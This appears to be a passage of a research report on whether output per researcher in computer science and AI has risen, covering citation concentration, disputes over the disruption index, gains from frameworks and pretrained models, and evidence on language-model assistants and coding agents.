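Calculating output per researcher from these figures would require a count of authors, which Ma and colleagues do not provide. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and report rising academic impact in all five subfields they compared. But a subfield's impact can rise simply because it has more authors. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) tracks output per author by field, but it uses whole and fractional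 paper counts without citation weights.

Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) followed 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they found that researchers who moved from universities to companies went on to produce less-cited work. This result covers only people who made that move, so it does not show a trend across the field. It may also reflect what companies allow their staff to publish.

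### Do large fields keep citing the same papers?

A new paper's citation count also depends on how much attention older papers still get. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a subject publishes more papers a year, its most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

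The ranking of the top papers also changed less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking in the next. Their model predicts a correlation of 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They suggest that readers with too much to read understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors cite those papers to show where their work fits. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that they compete and none spreads through the whole field.

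Large fields tend to be mature, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. In a regression that accounts for subject and calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging (Chu and Evans, *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*). A hundredfold increase would add 0.18, well under half of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Some of the remaining effect may be statistical, because the gaps between papers are usually narrower in a small field, where a few citations can reorder the top 50.

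Chu and Evans plot the ten largest subjects separately, including both artificial intelligence and computer science theory and methods. They report that the pattern holds within large fields, but give no separate figures for these two in the main text. Their data end in 2014, before most of the growth in machine learning.

Machine learning has since produced many papers that quickly became famous. NeurIPS alone published 283 papers between 2014 and 2024 that have at least 1,000 citations each. This is consistent with Chu and Evans, who found that papers reaching the top of a large field usually do so fast. Their model predicts that a successful paper published in 1980 takes a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a small field and less than one year in a very large one. A better test would be whether the list of most-cited AI papers has changed more slowly from year to year since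 2014.

If the pattern holds in machine learning, more references go to established papers, and recent authors receive fewer citations for equally useful work. This biases raw citation counts in the opposite direction from inflation.

### Has computer science become less disruptive?

A paper can attract many citations by improving an established method or by making that method obsolete. The CD index, or disruption index, tries to distinguish these cases by checking whether later papers that cite a work also cite the work's own references:

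CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 for work that consolidates earlier research to 1 for work that replaces it. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12, for example, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 over a five-year window, because later papers mostly cited it without also citing the models it replaced.

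In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. The average fell by more than 90% in each of four broad areas of research, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant. Because far more researchers were working in 2010 than in 1945, a constant number would mean a steep fall in highly disruptive papers per researcher.

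Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to papers whose references are missing from the database. If a paper has no recorded references, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of one. A plotting error had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original graphs of the index's distribution, although they still counted toward the averages. Holst and colleagues used another database to check 100 such papers without recorded references, and found that 93 had reference lists.

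In an invented example, papers with properly recorded references always average 0.02 on the disruption index, while papers with no recorded references score one. If 20% of papers lack references, the overall average is 0.216. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 5%, the average falls to 0.069, a drop of about two-thirds caused entirely by the change in the database. The same error can also distort the count of highly disruptive papers, so the stability of that count is weak evidence about breakthroughs per researcher.

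Holst and colleagues also tested computer science separately, using 1.68 million papers from 1970 to 2010 in a citation dataset based on DBLP. Of these, 182,398 had a score of one, and 85% of that group had no recorded references. The decline disappeared when they removed the papers that scored one, and removing the papers without references had a similar effect.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) argue in their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that the general database their critics used contains millions of items that are not research, such as editorials, letters and books, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Even after excluding everything without references, they find that average disruptiveness across science fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also point out that the critics' own regression still shows a statistically significant decline.

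In that regression, though, accounting for missing references reduces the estimated fall in the index by 2011 from 0.16 to 0.04. With almost 40 million papers, even a tiny change would be statistically significant. For science as a whole, the evidence suggests that missing references explain much, but not all, of the reported decline. In computer science, the case for any decline before 2010 is weaker. Children's books and popular guides are unlikely to distort a dataset that covers only computer science, although editorials still might.

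Citation inflation also affects the index. When a paper cites more sources, later papers are more likely to cite at least one of them, which tends to lower the paper's score. Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023) adjusted for growth in publications and differences in impact in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* Their weighted index stayed close to neutral for fifty years and has risen modestly since 2000.

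Evidence from AI since 2010 is mixed. Wu and colleagues, a group that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies of disruption, most of which report a decline. In one of the exceptions, Tang, Li and Yi (2024) found that the average disruptiveness of 646,100 AI papers fell until 2014 and then rose until the data ended in 2019. The timing of the rise fits the spread of deep learning, which replaced many earlier methods. The rise could also reflect an influx of newcomers who cited the latest model without citing the research behind it.

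Other studies in the same list found declines. A 2024 article by Tang and coauthors in the *Journal of Informetrics* measured disruption from the text of papers instead of citations, and concluded that AI papers were becoming less disruptive. Cao and Cai (2026) found that AI patents had also become less disruptive over the past two decades. Even a clear rise in disruptiveness would not establish higher output per researcher, because the index doesn't count improvements to existing methods, which account for much of the progress on benchmarks.

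### Could citations test the recent gain in output?

Citation weights could help explain the 41% rise in fractional papers among authors who posted computer science papers on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025. As an invented example, suppose the average normalized weight of these authors' papers fell from 1.4 in 2021 to 1.1 in 2025. Their citation-weighted output would then rise by only 11%, which would suggest that many of the additional papers attracted little interest. If the average weight stayed at 1.4, the full 41% rise would remain. The average weight for these authors can change even though the field's average stays at one, because they are only part of the field.

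The test would still measure these authors' output relative to everyone else's, so if newcomers' papers became less influential, continuing authors' weights would rise even if their own work had not changed. The result will also take years, because with a five-year window, the citation record for papers published in 2025 will not be complete until the end of 2030. In late 2026, the most recent papers with a nearly complete record are from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

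## What work did software frameworks, shared code and pretrained models save?

Software frameworks, shared code and pretrained models saved machine learning researchers much of the programming they once had to do before getting a project's first result. No study appears to have measured how many hours these tools saved. The evidence consists of researchers' recollections, records of which tools papers used, and a few studies of what happened after a new tool came out.

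The table follows a typical project in which a researcher designs a new neural network layer and tests it on a public benchmark. The dates are approximate because laboratories changed their habits at different times.

| Step | Work around 2010 | What shortened it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading, and judging what was practical to build | Little directly, but frameworks made more designs practical | – |
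| Model code | Writing layers, often in the laboratory's own software | Ready-made layers in shared libraries | 2000s and 2010s |
| Gradients | Deriving formulas by hand and coding them | Automatic differentiation | Widely after 2015 |
| Running on chips | Writing special code for graphics processors | Ready-made routines inside frameworks | Early to mid-2010s |
| Training | Starting from random values | Pretrained models | Mid-2010s in vision, after 2018 in language |
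| Baselines | Rebuilding rival methods from their papers | Shared code | Gradually from 2014 to 2024 |
| Tuning | Trying settings by hand | Automated search, which many researchers did not use | 2010s |
| Writing | Drafting text and making figures | Little before language-model assistants | After 2022 |

### Automatic differentiation

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. This requires the gradient, which lists how much the loss changes when each parameter changes.

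Suppose a researcher invents a layer that lets through a variable share of its input. The simplest version has one input, x, and two parameters, w and b:

y = x · s, where s = σ(wx + b)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its derivative is s(1 − s). Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to y, which the later layers supply. A researcher working by hand would use the chain rule to derive three formulas:

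- derivative for w: g · x² · s(1 − s)
- derivative for b: g · x · s(1 − s)
- derivative for x: g · [s + x · w · s(1 − s)]

Earlier layers need the derivative for x, which has two terms because x affects the output both directly and through s. With x = 2, w = 3, b = −6 and g = 1, s is 0.5 and the derivatives for w, b and x are 1, 0.5 and 2. A researcher who forgot the second term would get 0.5 for x instead of 2, and the program would still run but train badly. Real layers work on large arrays of numbers, and every change to the design meant new formulas and new code.

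With automatic differentiation, the researcher writes only the code for y. The framework treats it as a chain of simple operations, a = wx + b, then s = σ(a), then y = x · s, and already has the derivative of each. It works backward from g = 1:

- s receives g · x = 2
- a receives 2 · s(1 − s) = 0.5
- b receives 0.5, and w receives 0.5 · x = 1
- x receives 0.5 · w = 1.5 through a, plus g · s = 0.5 directly, which makes 2.

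A framework's automatic differentiation gives the same derivatives as the hand-derived formulas, and it cannot omit a term. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) rates its speed as comparable to that of hand-coded derivatives, although a naive implementation can be slow. Researchers could instead estimate each derivative by changing one parameter slightly and running the network again. But a network with a million parameters would need about a million extra runs per gradient, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) warns that rounding errors can make the results highly inaccurate.

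Automatic differentiation dates from the 1960s, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but machine learning researchers were slow to adopt it. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) reports that they still put considerable effort into deriving gradients by hand, and that many may not have known of the alternative. Theano, a framework from the University of Montreal, offered it by then, but *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) lists Theano among several early tools that were hard to learn and needed a lot of routine code.

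In Theano and the first version of TensorFlow, researchers described the whole calculation as a graph before running any of it. PyTorch records each operation as ordinary Python code runs, so a network can contain loops or take a different shape for each input sentence. Several of the 23 machine learning practitioners interviewed by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell said they had moved to PyTorch because they found TensorFlow's graphs counterintuitive. TensorFlow later adopted PyTorch's approach.

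Automatic differentiation saved the most work for people who invented new layers or loss functions. Anyone who combined standard layers could already use a library such as Torch, whose layers came with their derivatives. *The history and future prospects of open data and open source software* (2021) dates Torch to 2002. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that differentiation became one of the first tasks to have standard software because it takes many steps that barely differ between models. Preparing data takes fewer steps, but they differ for every dataset, so researchers still do much of this themselves.

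### Shared code

Researchers who propose a new method have to compare it with earlier ones, known as baselines. Without the original code, they must rebuild each baseline from its written description. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). One recalled spending "like 90% of our time re-implementing papers". Participants also said that new students used to need six months to get started and now need a few weeks.

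If rebuilding methods took 90% of a project and shared code eliminated that work, researchers could finish ten projects in the time they used to spend on one. If rebuilding took 30%, they could finish only 1.4. The interviews aren't enough to tell which figure is closer, because nobody recorded the time. But fractional output per author in arXiv's AI categories fell slightly after 2010–2012, so any tenfold saving must have gone mostly into something other than more papers.

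Code is easier to reuse when researchers use the same framework. *Deep Learning in Mining Biological Data* (2020) searched about 2,000 arXiv papers from March 2017 and identified six leading tools, including TensorFlow, PyTorch, Caffe and Theano. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report that by June 2022 PyTorch alone accounted for 62% of public paper implementations.

Papers also increasingly came with the code and data used in their experiments. In Coakley and colleagues' sample of 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

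These figures overstate how much usable code there is, because the study checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for 48.3% of them. They also cite a project that tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers from scratch and succeeded for 63.4%. This suggests that a researcher without the code might have worked for weeks and still failed on more than a third of papers.

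Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers whose findings others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They inferred this rather than testing it directly, by applying an earlier study's success rates to every year. That study had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with open data only (33%). The estimate therefore rises automatically as more papers share code, and the rates come from only 22 papers.

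Conference rules do not seem to have caused the increase in code sharing. The share of papers with open code was already rising by 4.2 percentage points a year before NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist in 2019, and rose by 5.8 points a year afterward. Across all seven types of documentation in the study, improvement was no more likely to speed up than to slow down after a conference introduced a checklist or similar guidance.

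Authors may share code partly because it attracts citations. Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, matched 19,109 machine learning papers with code on GitHub to 16,833 papers without code. The matched papers came out in the same month and had similar topics, team sizes and types of author affiliation. After a paper's first code repository appeared, its monthly citations rose by about 22% relative to papers without code. The estimate excludes the most-cited papers and adjusts for the boost from publication in a conference or journal.

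Papers with code still averaged 4.4 citations a month, compared with 0.5 for those without. Kang's method compares each paper with its own earlier record, so a constant gap between the groups would not bias the result. But the result could be biased if the papers that attract code would have kept gaining readers for longer anyway. Kang found no sign of this in the six months before the code appeared, though many papers are too new at that point to show a trend.

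The dissertation also tests whether people use the code. In April 2021, 60.5% of implementations used PyTorch and 13.2% used TensorFlow. Kang's estimates imply that this gap gave a paper with PyTorch code about 8% more citations a month than one with TensorFlow code. That would suggest people use the code, because the choice of framework should not matter if code only made a paper more visible. But Kang suggests another explanation, that busy researchers treat a popular framework as a shortcut for deciding what to read. Under either explanation, the study doesn't measure how much time readers save, only how widely work spreads.

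### Pretrained models

A pretrained model starts with parameter values that earlier training has made useful, whereas a new network normally starts with random values and has to learn everything from the examples for its task. BERT, a language model from Google, learned by predicting missing words in a large body of text from the words on both sides of each gap.

A researcher can sort film reviews into positive, negative and mixed by adding a small output layer to the pretrained model BERT. The smaller version of BERT represents each text as 768 numbers, so the new layer needs 3 × 768 weights and 3 offsets, or 2,307 parameters. Only these start from random values, while the other 110 million or so start from their pretrained values. The researcher then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on labeled reviews. Fine-tuning needs far fewer labeled examples and much less computing power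 than training the whole network from scratch. It also saves design work, because researchers can adapt the same model to many tasks that used to need separate architectures.

Vision researchers reused networks trained on ImageNet, and language researchers later did the same with models such as BERT. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the main archive for language research cited BERT, according to Gururaja and colleagues, although not all of them used it. Meta's Llama models, first released in 2023, then became a common starting point for other open models, as *The novelty exposed* (2026) recounts.

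Most researchers who study large pretrained models now leave the pretraining to someone else. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that 13.3% of papers on such models dealt with pretraining, while 36.1% adapted or analyzed models after that stage and 48.7% studied how they run once trained. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44.0% of papers using a single family of language models in 2026 used one with downloadable parameters. The rest used closed models, which researchers reach through a company's interface without handling the parameters.

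*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) tracked language-model researchers' contributions on GitHub over 21 weeks and estimates that they rose by 40–140% after the release of the first Llama, a pretrained model. GPT-4 came out less than three weeks later, and interest in ChatGPT was already growing, so the study does not claim to isolate Llama's effect. GitHub contributions are mostly changes to code, so a rise could mean that researchers finished more projects or that they spent more of their time programming.

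### Did a new research tool ever raise output?

A natural experiment, in which a tool arrives unexpectedly and helps some researchers more than others, would be more convincing than adoption figures. TensorFlow's launch has been used this way, but to study companies. *Engineering value* (2022) links the launch to a rise of about $11 million in a firm's market value for every 1% increase in its employees' AI skills, but this result does not measure researchers' output.

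The closest test in computer science comes from Microsoft's launch of Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for the Xbox, in November 2010. Hackers soon released software that let it work with other devices, so researchers could buy a tool for tasks that had required complex custom algorithms. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) compared researchers who had already published on motion sensing with similar researchers who had not, over the four years before and after the launch.

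Average output among the motion-sensing researchers rose from 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while the comparison group's fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The estimated gain was 9%, compared with 65% for researchers who took up motion sensing only after the launch. Part of the larger gain is automatic, because researchers counted as entering the subject must have published on it. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers reduced the gain to 36%, and part of that may be because researchers who branch out differ from those who don't. Both the existing motion-sensing researchers and the newcomers also gained when Furman and Teodoridis weighted papers by citations.

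Kinect automated a core part of the specialists' work, yet their output rose by only 9%. Some of that increase may have come from joining more teams, since the study counts each paper in full for every coauthor. A machine learning framework could have a larger effect because it helps with almost every project, but the Kinect result is a reason to doubt that saving a lot of work on one task increases the number of papers by as much.

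### Where the saved time may have gone

Furman and Teodoridis note that their prediction of higher output depends on publication standards staying the same after the tool arrives. In machine learning, standards may have risen. One participant told Gururaja and colleagues that reviewers now expect an academic system to match the accuracy of Google's, which nobody used to expect. Participants also said that better software had increased the scope of their projects.

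Some of the extra work is running more experiments. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* asked authors how they tested their methods. A typical paper tuned about four baselines as well as its own method, and reported four results for each model on each task to show how much they varied. Almost half of those who tuned their models' settings did it by hand, and researchers typically trained a model fewer than 50 times when searching for good settings. Mila, a Montreal research institute, helped develop an automated tuning tool. Its paper *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* cites the survey as evidence that most researchers were not benefiting from such tools.

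Papers may also need ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters. *Position* (2024) found that 131 of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022 compared methods on benchmarks and 73 included ablations. An earlier review of papers from the same conference, *NIPS* (2018), found comparison experiments in almost all papers that reported experiments, so any growth since then must have come from more or larger comparisons per paper. No published series appears to track the number of baselines or ablations over time, so the evidence that experimental demands rose comes mainly from researchers' memories.

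Documentation is an exception to these savings because preparing it takes authors time, even if it saves more for the people who reuse their work. Coakley and colleagues checked papers for seven items, including code, data, hardware and experimental settings. The share that provided at least five rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024.

Larger experiments could use up the time that better tools save. Suppose an early paper compares a new method with two baselines on three datasets, running each combination once. If each of the 9 runs takes four hours of a researcher's attention, the experiments take 36 hours. A later paper compares its method with four baselines and three ablations on six datasets, running each combination four times. That makes 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 runs. Even if better tools cut the attention needed to 15 minutes per run, the experiments take 48 hours, a third more than before.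 The later paper has stronger evidence, but the number of papers per researcher would not measure that improvement.

Work that has become easier also stops counting as a contribution. Participants in Gururaja and colleagues' study described a wave of papers after each major advance, applying the new method to one task after another. Once everyone expects a fine-tuned BERT model to do well on a new task, another paper showing this becomes hard to publish. Researchers then have to find something less obvious to study, and a faster framework helps less with that.

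## Have language-model assistants raised output per researcher?

Language-model assistants have increased how much text and code researchers produce. They have probably also raised the number of papers their users publish, by roughly 10–20% in the first year and a half after ChatGPT came out. It is hard to prove that the assistants caused this gain, because researchers choose when to start using them. The evidence that each researcher now discovers more is much weaker.

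An assistant can greatly increase how much text or code a researcher produces while only slightly increasing how many projects they finish. If drafting takes 10 days of a 100-day project and an assistant cuts it to 2, the researcher drafts five times as fast but finishes only 9% more projects a year. If the extra projects are ones the researcher would once have dropped as unpromising, discoveries rise by less than 9%.

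Computer scientists quickly adopted assistants for writing. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequencies that language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024, compared with up to 9% in mathematics. Mathematicians have since begun to use AI for more than wording. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints that disclosed substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in a sample from August. Some of that rise may be because authors became more willing to disclose their use of AI.

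### Do people who use assistants publish more?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined whether using an assistant affected how many papers researchers produced. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To identify assistant users, they had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They then flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites, and counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged abstract.

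Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv after adoption, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The arXiv gain was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. One would expect this difference if the assistants mainly saved people the work of writing in a second language.

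The detector examines only abstracts, misses authors who heavily edit the model's text, and cannot identify which team member used the model. Kusumegi and colleagues also excluded the core AI subfields because AI research was growing so fast that they might have mistaken its growth for an effect of the assistants. Their estimates therefore describe physicists, mathematicians and other computer scientists, and apply to machine learning only by analogy.

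The same study did include machine learning papers in its analysis of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

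This result means that elaborate prose, which used to be weak evidence of careful work, became weak evidence of careless work once anyone could produce it in seconds. It does not mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. Reviewers lost a shortcut for screening papers just as the number of papers surged, so some of the time authors saved on writing may have become extra work for reviewers.

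### How the first estimate created part of its own gain

The published gains are too high because of the way Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that their method finds a gain even when assistants have no effect at all. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n papers in a month is

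1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The more papers an author writes in a month, the more likely the detector is to flag at least one, so authors tend to be counted as adopters in busy months. The month before adoption, which was the baseline for measuring the gain, tends to be quiet because the detector by definition flagged nothing in it.

A hypothetical author posts either no papers or two papers each month, with equal probability, and so averages one. A detector flags 20% of papers at random. In any month before the first flag, the author either posted nothing (probability 0.5) or posted two papers that were not flagged (0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32). These months average 2 × 0.32 / 0.82, or 0.78 papers. Months after the first flag are not restricted in this way, so they average one paper. The analyst therefore sees a 28% gain, although the author's habits never changed.

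Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis with real papers. Their version of the original method gave an average gain of 43%. Replacing the detector with random flags gave a gain of 35%, and flagging abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find" gave 45%. They also ran the real detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and still found a gain of 12%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept the problem but argue that it explains only part of the gain. The size of the false gain depends on how many papers are flagged. Renault and colleagues had averaged results from randomly flagging 10%, 20% and 30% of papers, but the detector flagged 14.7%. When Kusumegi and colleagues flagged papers at random at that rate, the detector's gain exceeded the false one by about 13%.

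Renault and colleagues' own figures give a similar answer, though the two teams disagree about what their results prove. On the logarithmic scale both teams used, random flags produced a false gain of 0.16 at a 10% rate and 0.31 at 20%, which suggests about 0.23 at 14.7%. Subtracting this from the 0.36 that Renault's team found with the detector leaves 0.13, or a gain of about 14%.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tried methods that avoid the dating problem. One compared output in the first half of 2024 with output in the first half of 2022 for authors who had flagged papers in 2023. Another compared each month's new adopters with a group that included people who would adopt later, so the same distortion affected both groups. The table shows all the estimates converted to percentages. Figures in brackets use a stricter threshold for flagging a paper.

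| Method | Estimated gain for adopters | Gain when AI could have had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, as replicated by Renault and colleagues | 43% | 12% before ChatGPT, 35% with random flags |
| Original method, minus random flags at the detector's rate | 13% (20%) | – |
| First half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17% (25%) | −1% (0%) |
| New adopters against a group including future adopters | 7% | Close to zero |

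The 17% estimate has no control group, so it includes any general rise in submissions over those two years. The 7% estimate is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group began using assistants during the study and may also have become more productive. An estimate between the two seems reasonable for arXiv authors outside AI up to mid-2024.

None of the four methods accounts for why researchers adopt a writing assistant when they do. A researcher with three nearly finished projects has a good reason to try one, and might have posted all three papers without it. Kusumegi and colleagues say they are not claiming cause and effect.

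The gain may have grown as the models improved. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes separate research linking adoption to 15% higher output in 2023 and 36% in 2024. That research also inferred adoption from traces in the text, so the same kind of selection could explain part of the increase.

When only some researchers adopt an assistant, the field's average output rises by less than theirs does. If half of all authors adopted one and each published 13% more, the average would rise by 6.5%. A rise of that size is compatible with output per author contributing very little to arXiv's growth in computer science papers after 2022. Many newcomers with one paper each could easily hide it by lowering the average.

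### Can an assistant replace a coauthor?

Assistants could also change output per author by changing the size of teams. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, examined team size using OpenAlex, a database of more than 300 million scholarly works. The share of single-author papers had been falling for decades. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the decline slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields.

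In computer science, the yearly change in the share of solo papers rose by about 1.7 percentage points. For example, a share that had been falling by one point a year would start rising by 0.7 points a year, though it could still take a long time to return to its old level. Solo papers remain a small minority. In journals and conferences that the database covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the overall decline slowed sharply but did not reverse.

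Matsui found the change even among authors who had never published alone, and it was largest among those with the fewest publications. It was weak or absent in chemistry and physics, where coauthors often run instruments that a language model cannot operate. People who wrote solo papers after 2022 stayed as close to the subjects of their earlier joint work as those who kept coauthoring, but their papers covered a 23% narrower range. This suggests they were doing part of their usual research alone, perhaps using a model for the code and statistics that a coauthor once supplied.

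Other explanations are possible. Large pandemic-era collaborations were ending at about the same time, although the fields where solo papers had declined most during the pandemic were not generally the ones where they recovered most. The change was also largest among preprints, where low-quality model-generated papers can appear without review. Matsui did not measure the quality of the solo papers.

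When coauthors separate and write the same total number of papers alone, their whole counts fall but their fractional output stays the same. Fractional output rises only if assistants let them finish more papers in total than they did together. Matsui's evidence is about how people divide work and does not establish that they finish more.

### More code and more experiments at OpenAI

Studies of preprints up to mid-2024 cover a period when researchers used language models mostly for writing. Companies that build the models now also use coding agents, which write programs, run them and correct errors with little supervision. OpenAI has described their effect on its own staff in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, and in a follow-up with the same title that November.

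By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. Agent-workdays measure an input to research, so eight hours an agent spends pursuing a mistake count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug.

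Spending on agents has a similar limitation. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports $2,400 for October, 62% more than in September. Researchers may have given the agents more work, but OpenAI notes that they also switched to more expensive models.

There are signs that the agents do useful work. OpenAI reports that researchers contribute code faster, and that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often, which also saves time for the experts who used to answer. Posts in one of the main internal support channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

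OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew significantly, so better assistants may not be the reason for more experiments per person. A researcher who used to wait for chips can run more trials without any help from an agent. The company also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, which differs from the author counts used for published papers.

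### From completed tasks to finished projects

Success on whole tasks is better evidence of saved labor than lines of code. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person, then used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. EconoTimes reports that on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increases may not come entirely from better agents.

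Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. A project that needs both will speed up in the monitoring but still be delayed by the coding.

A success rate is not a speed-up, because someone has to check the result. Consider tasks that take a person three hours. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the person has to start again after every failure, a 46% success rate brings the average time per task down to

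0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

The person completes about 40% more of these tasks. At a 25% success rate, the average time per task is 2.75 hours, and the gain is only 9%. The saving could be larger, because a failed attempt may leave usable code or need only a short correction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention.

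Researchers report larger gains. *wunan's shortform* relays figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users at the company estimated the effect on their own productivity. The median estimate was a doubling and the mean was more than a tripling, so a few people must have reported very large gains. The post also quotes a suspicion that the numbers are inflated. Heavy users are also a selected group, because people who benefit little from an assistant have less reason to use it heavily.

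OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them. If output were proportional to team size, each person would produce 67% more with agents.

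The implied gain is smaller if each person added to a team contributes less than the last, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. If output grew only with the square root of team size, losing four people out of ten would cut output by 23%, and agents would need to raise the remaining six people's output by just 29% to make up for the loss. The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to make the choice.

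Controlled trials are a check on such impressions because they compare similar people or tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. Afterward, they believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown no longer applies because agents have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

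Another field experiment, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave consultants access to an earlier language model. When tasks were within the model's abilities, they completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced better results. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than people working without it. In research, it is harder to tell which tasks are beyond a model's abilities, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. A plausible but wrong result can misdirect a project for weeks.

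Such trials are difficult to repeat with today's agents. Researchers who direct several agents all day may refuse to work without them, or may keep the tasks best suited to agents out of the trial. Either would bias the estimate downward. A trial lasting a few hours would also miss projects that people start only because agents make them practical.

Even a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up coding would need to be converted into an estimate for research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post, guesses that AI speeds up engineering at a leading company by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only about 1.15. These figures are consistent if engineering accounts for about 35% of the time progress takes and nothing else gets faster. A step that originally took 100 days would then take 65 + 35 / 1.6, or about 87 days, and would still take 65 days if engineering became instantaneous.

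### Are researchers discovering more?

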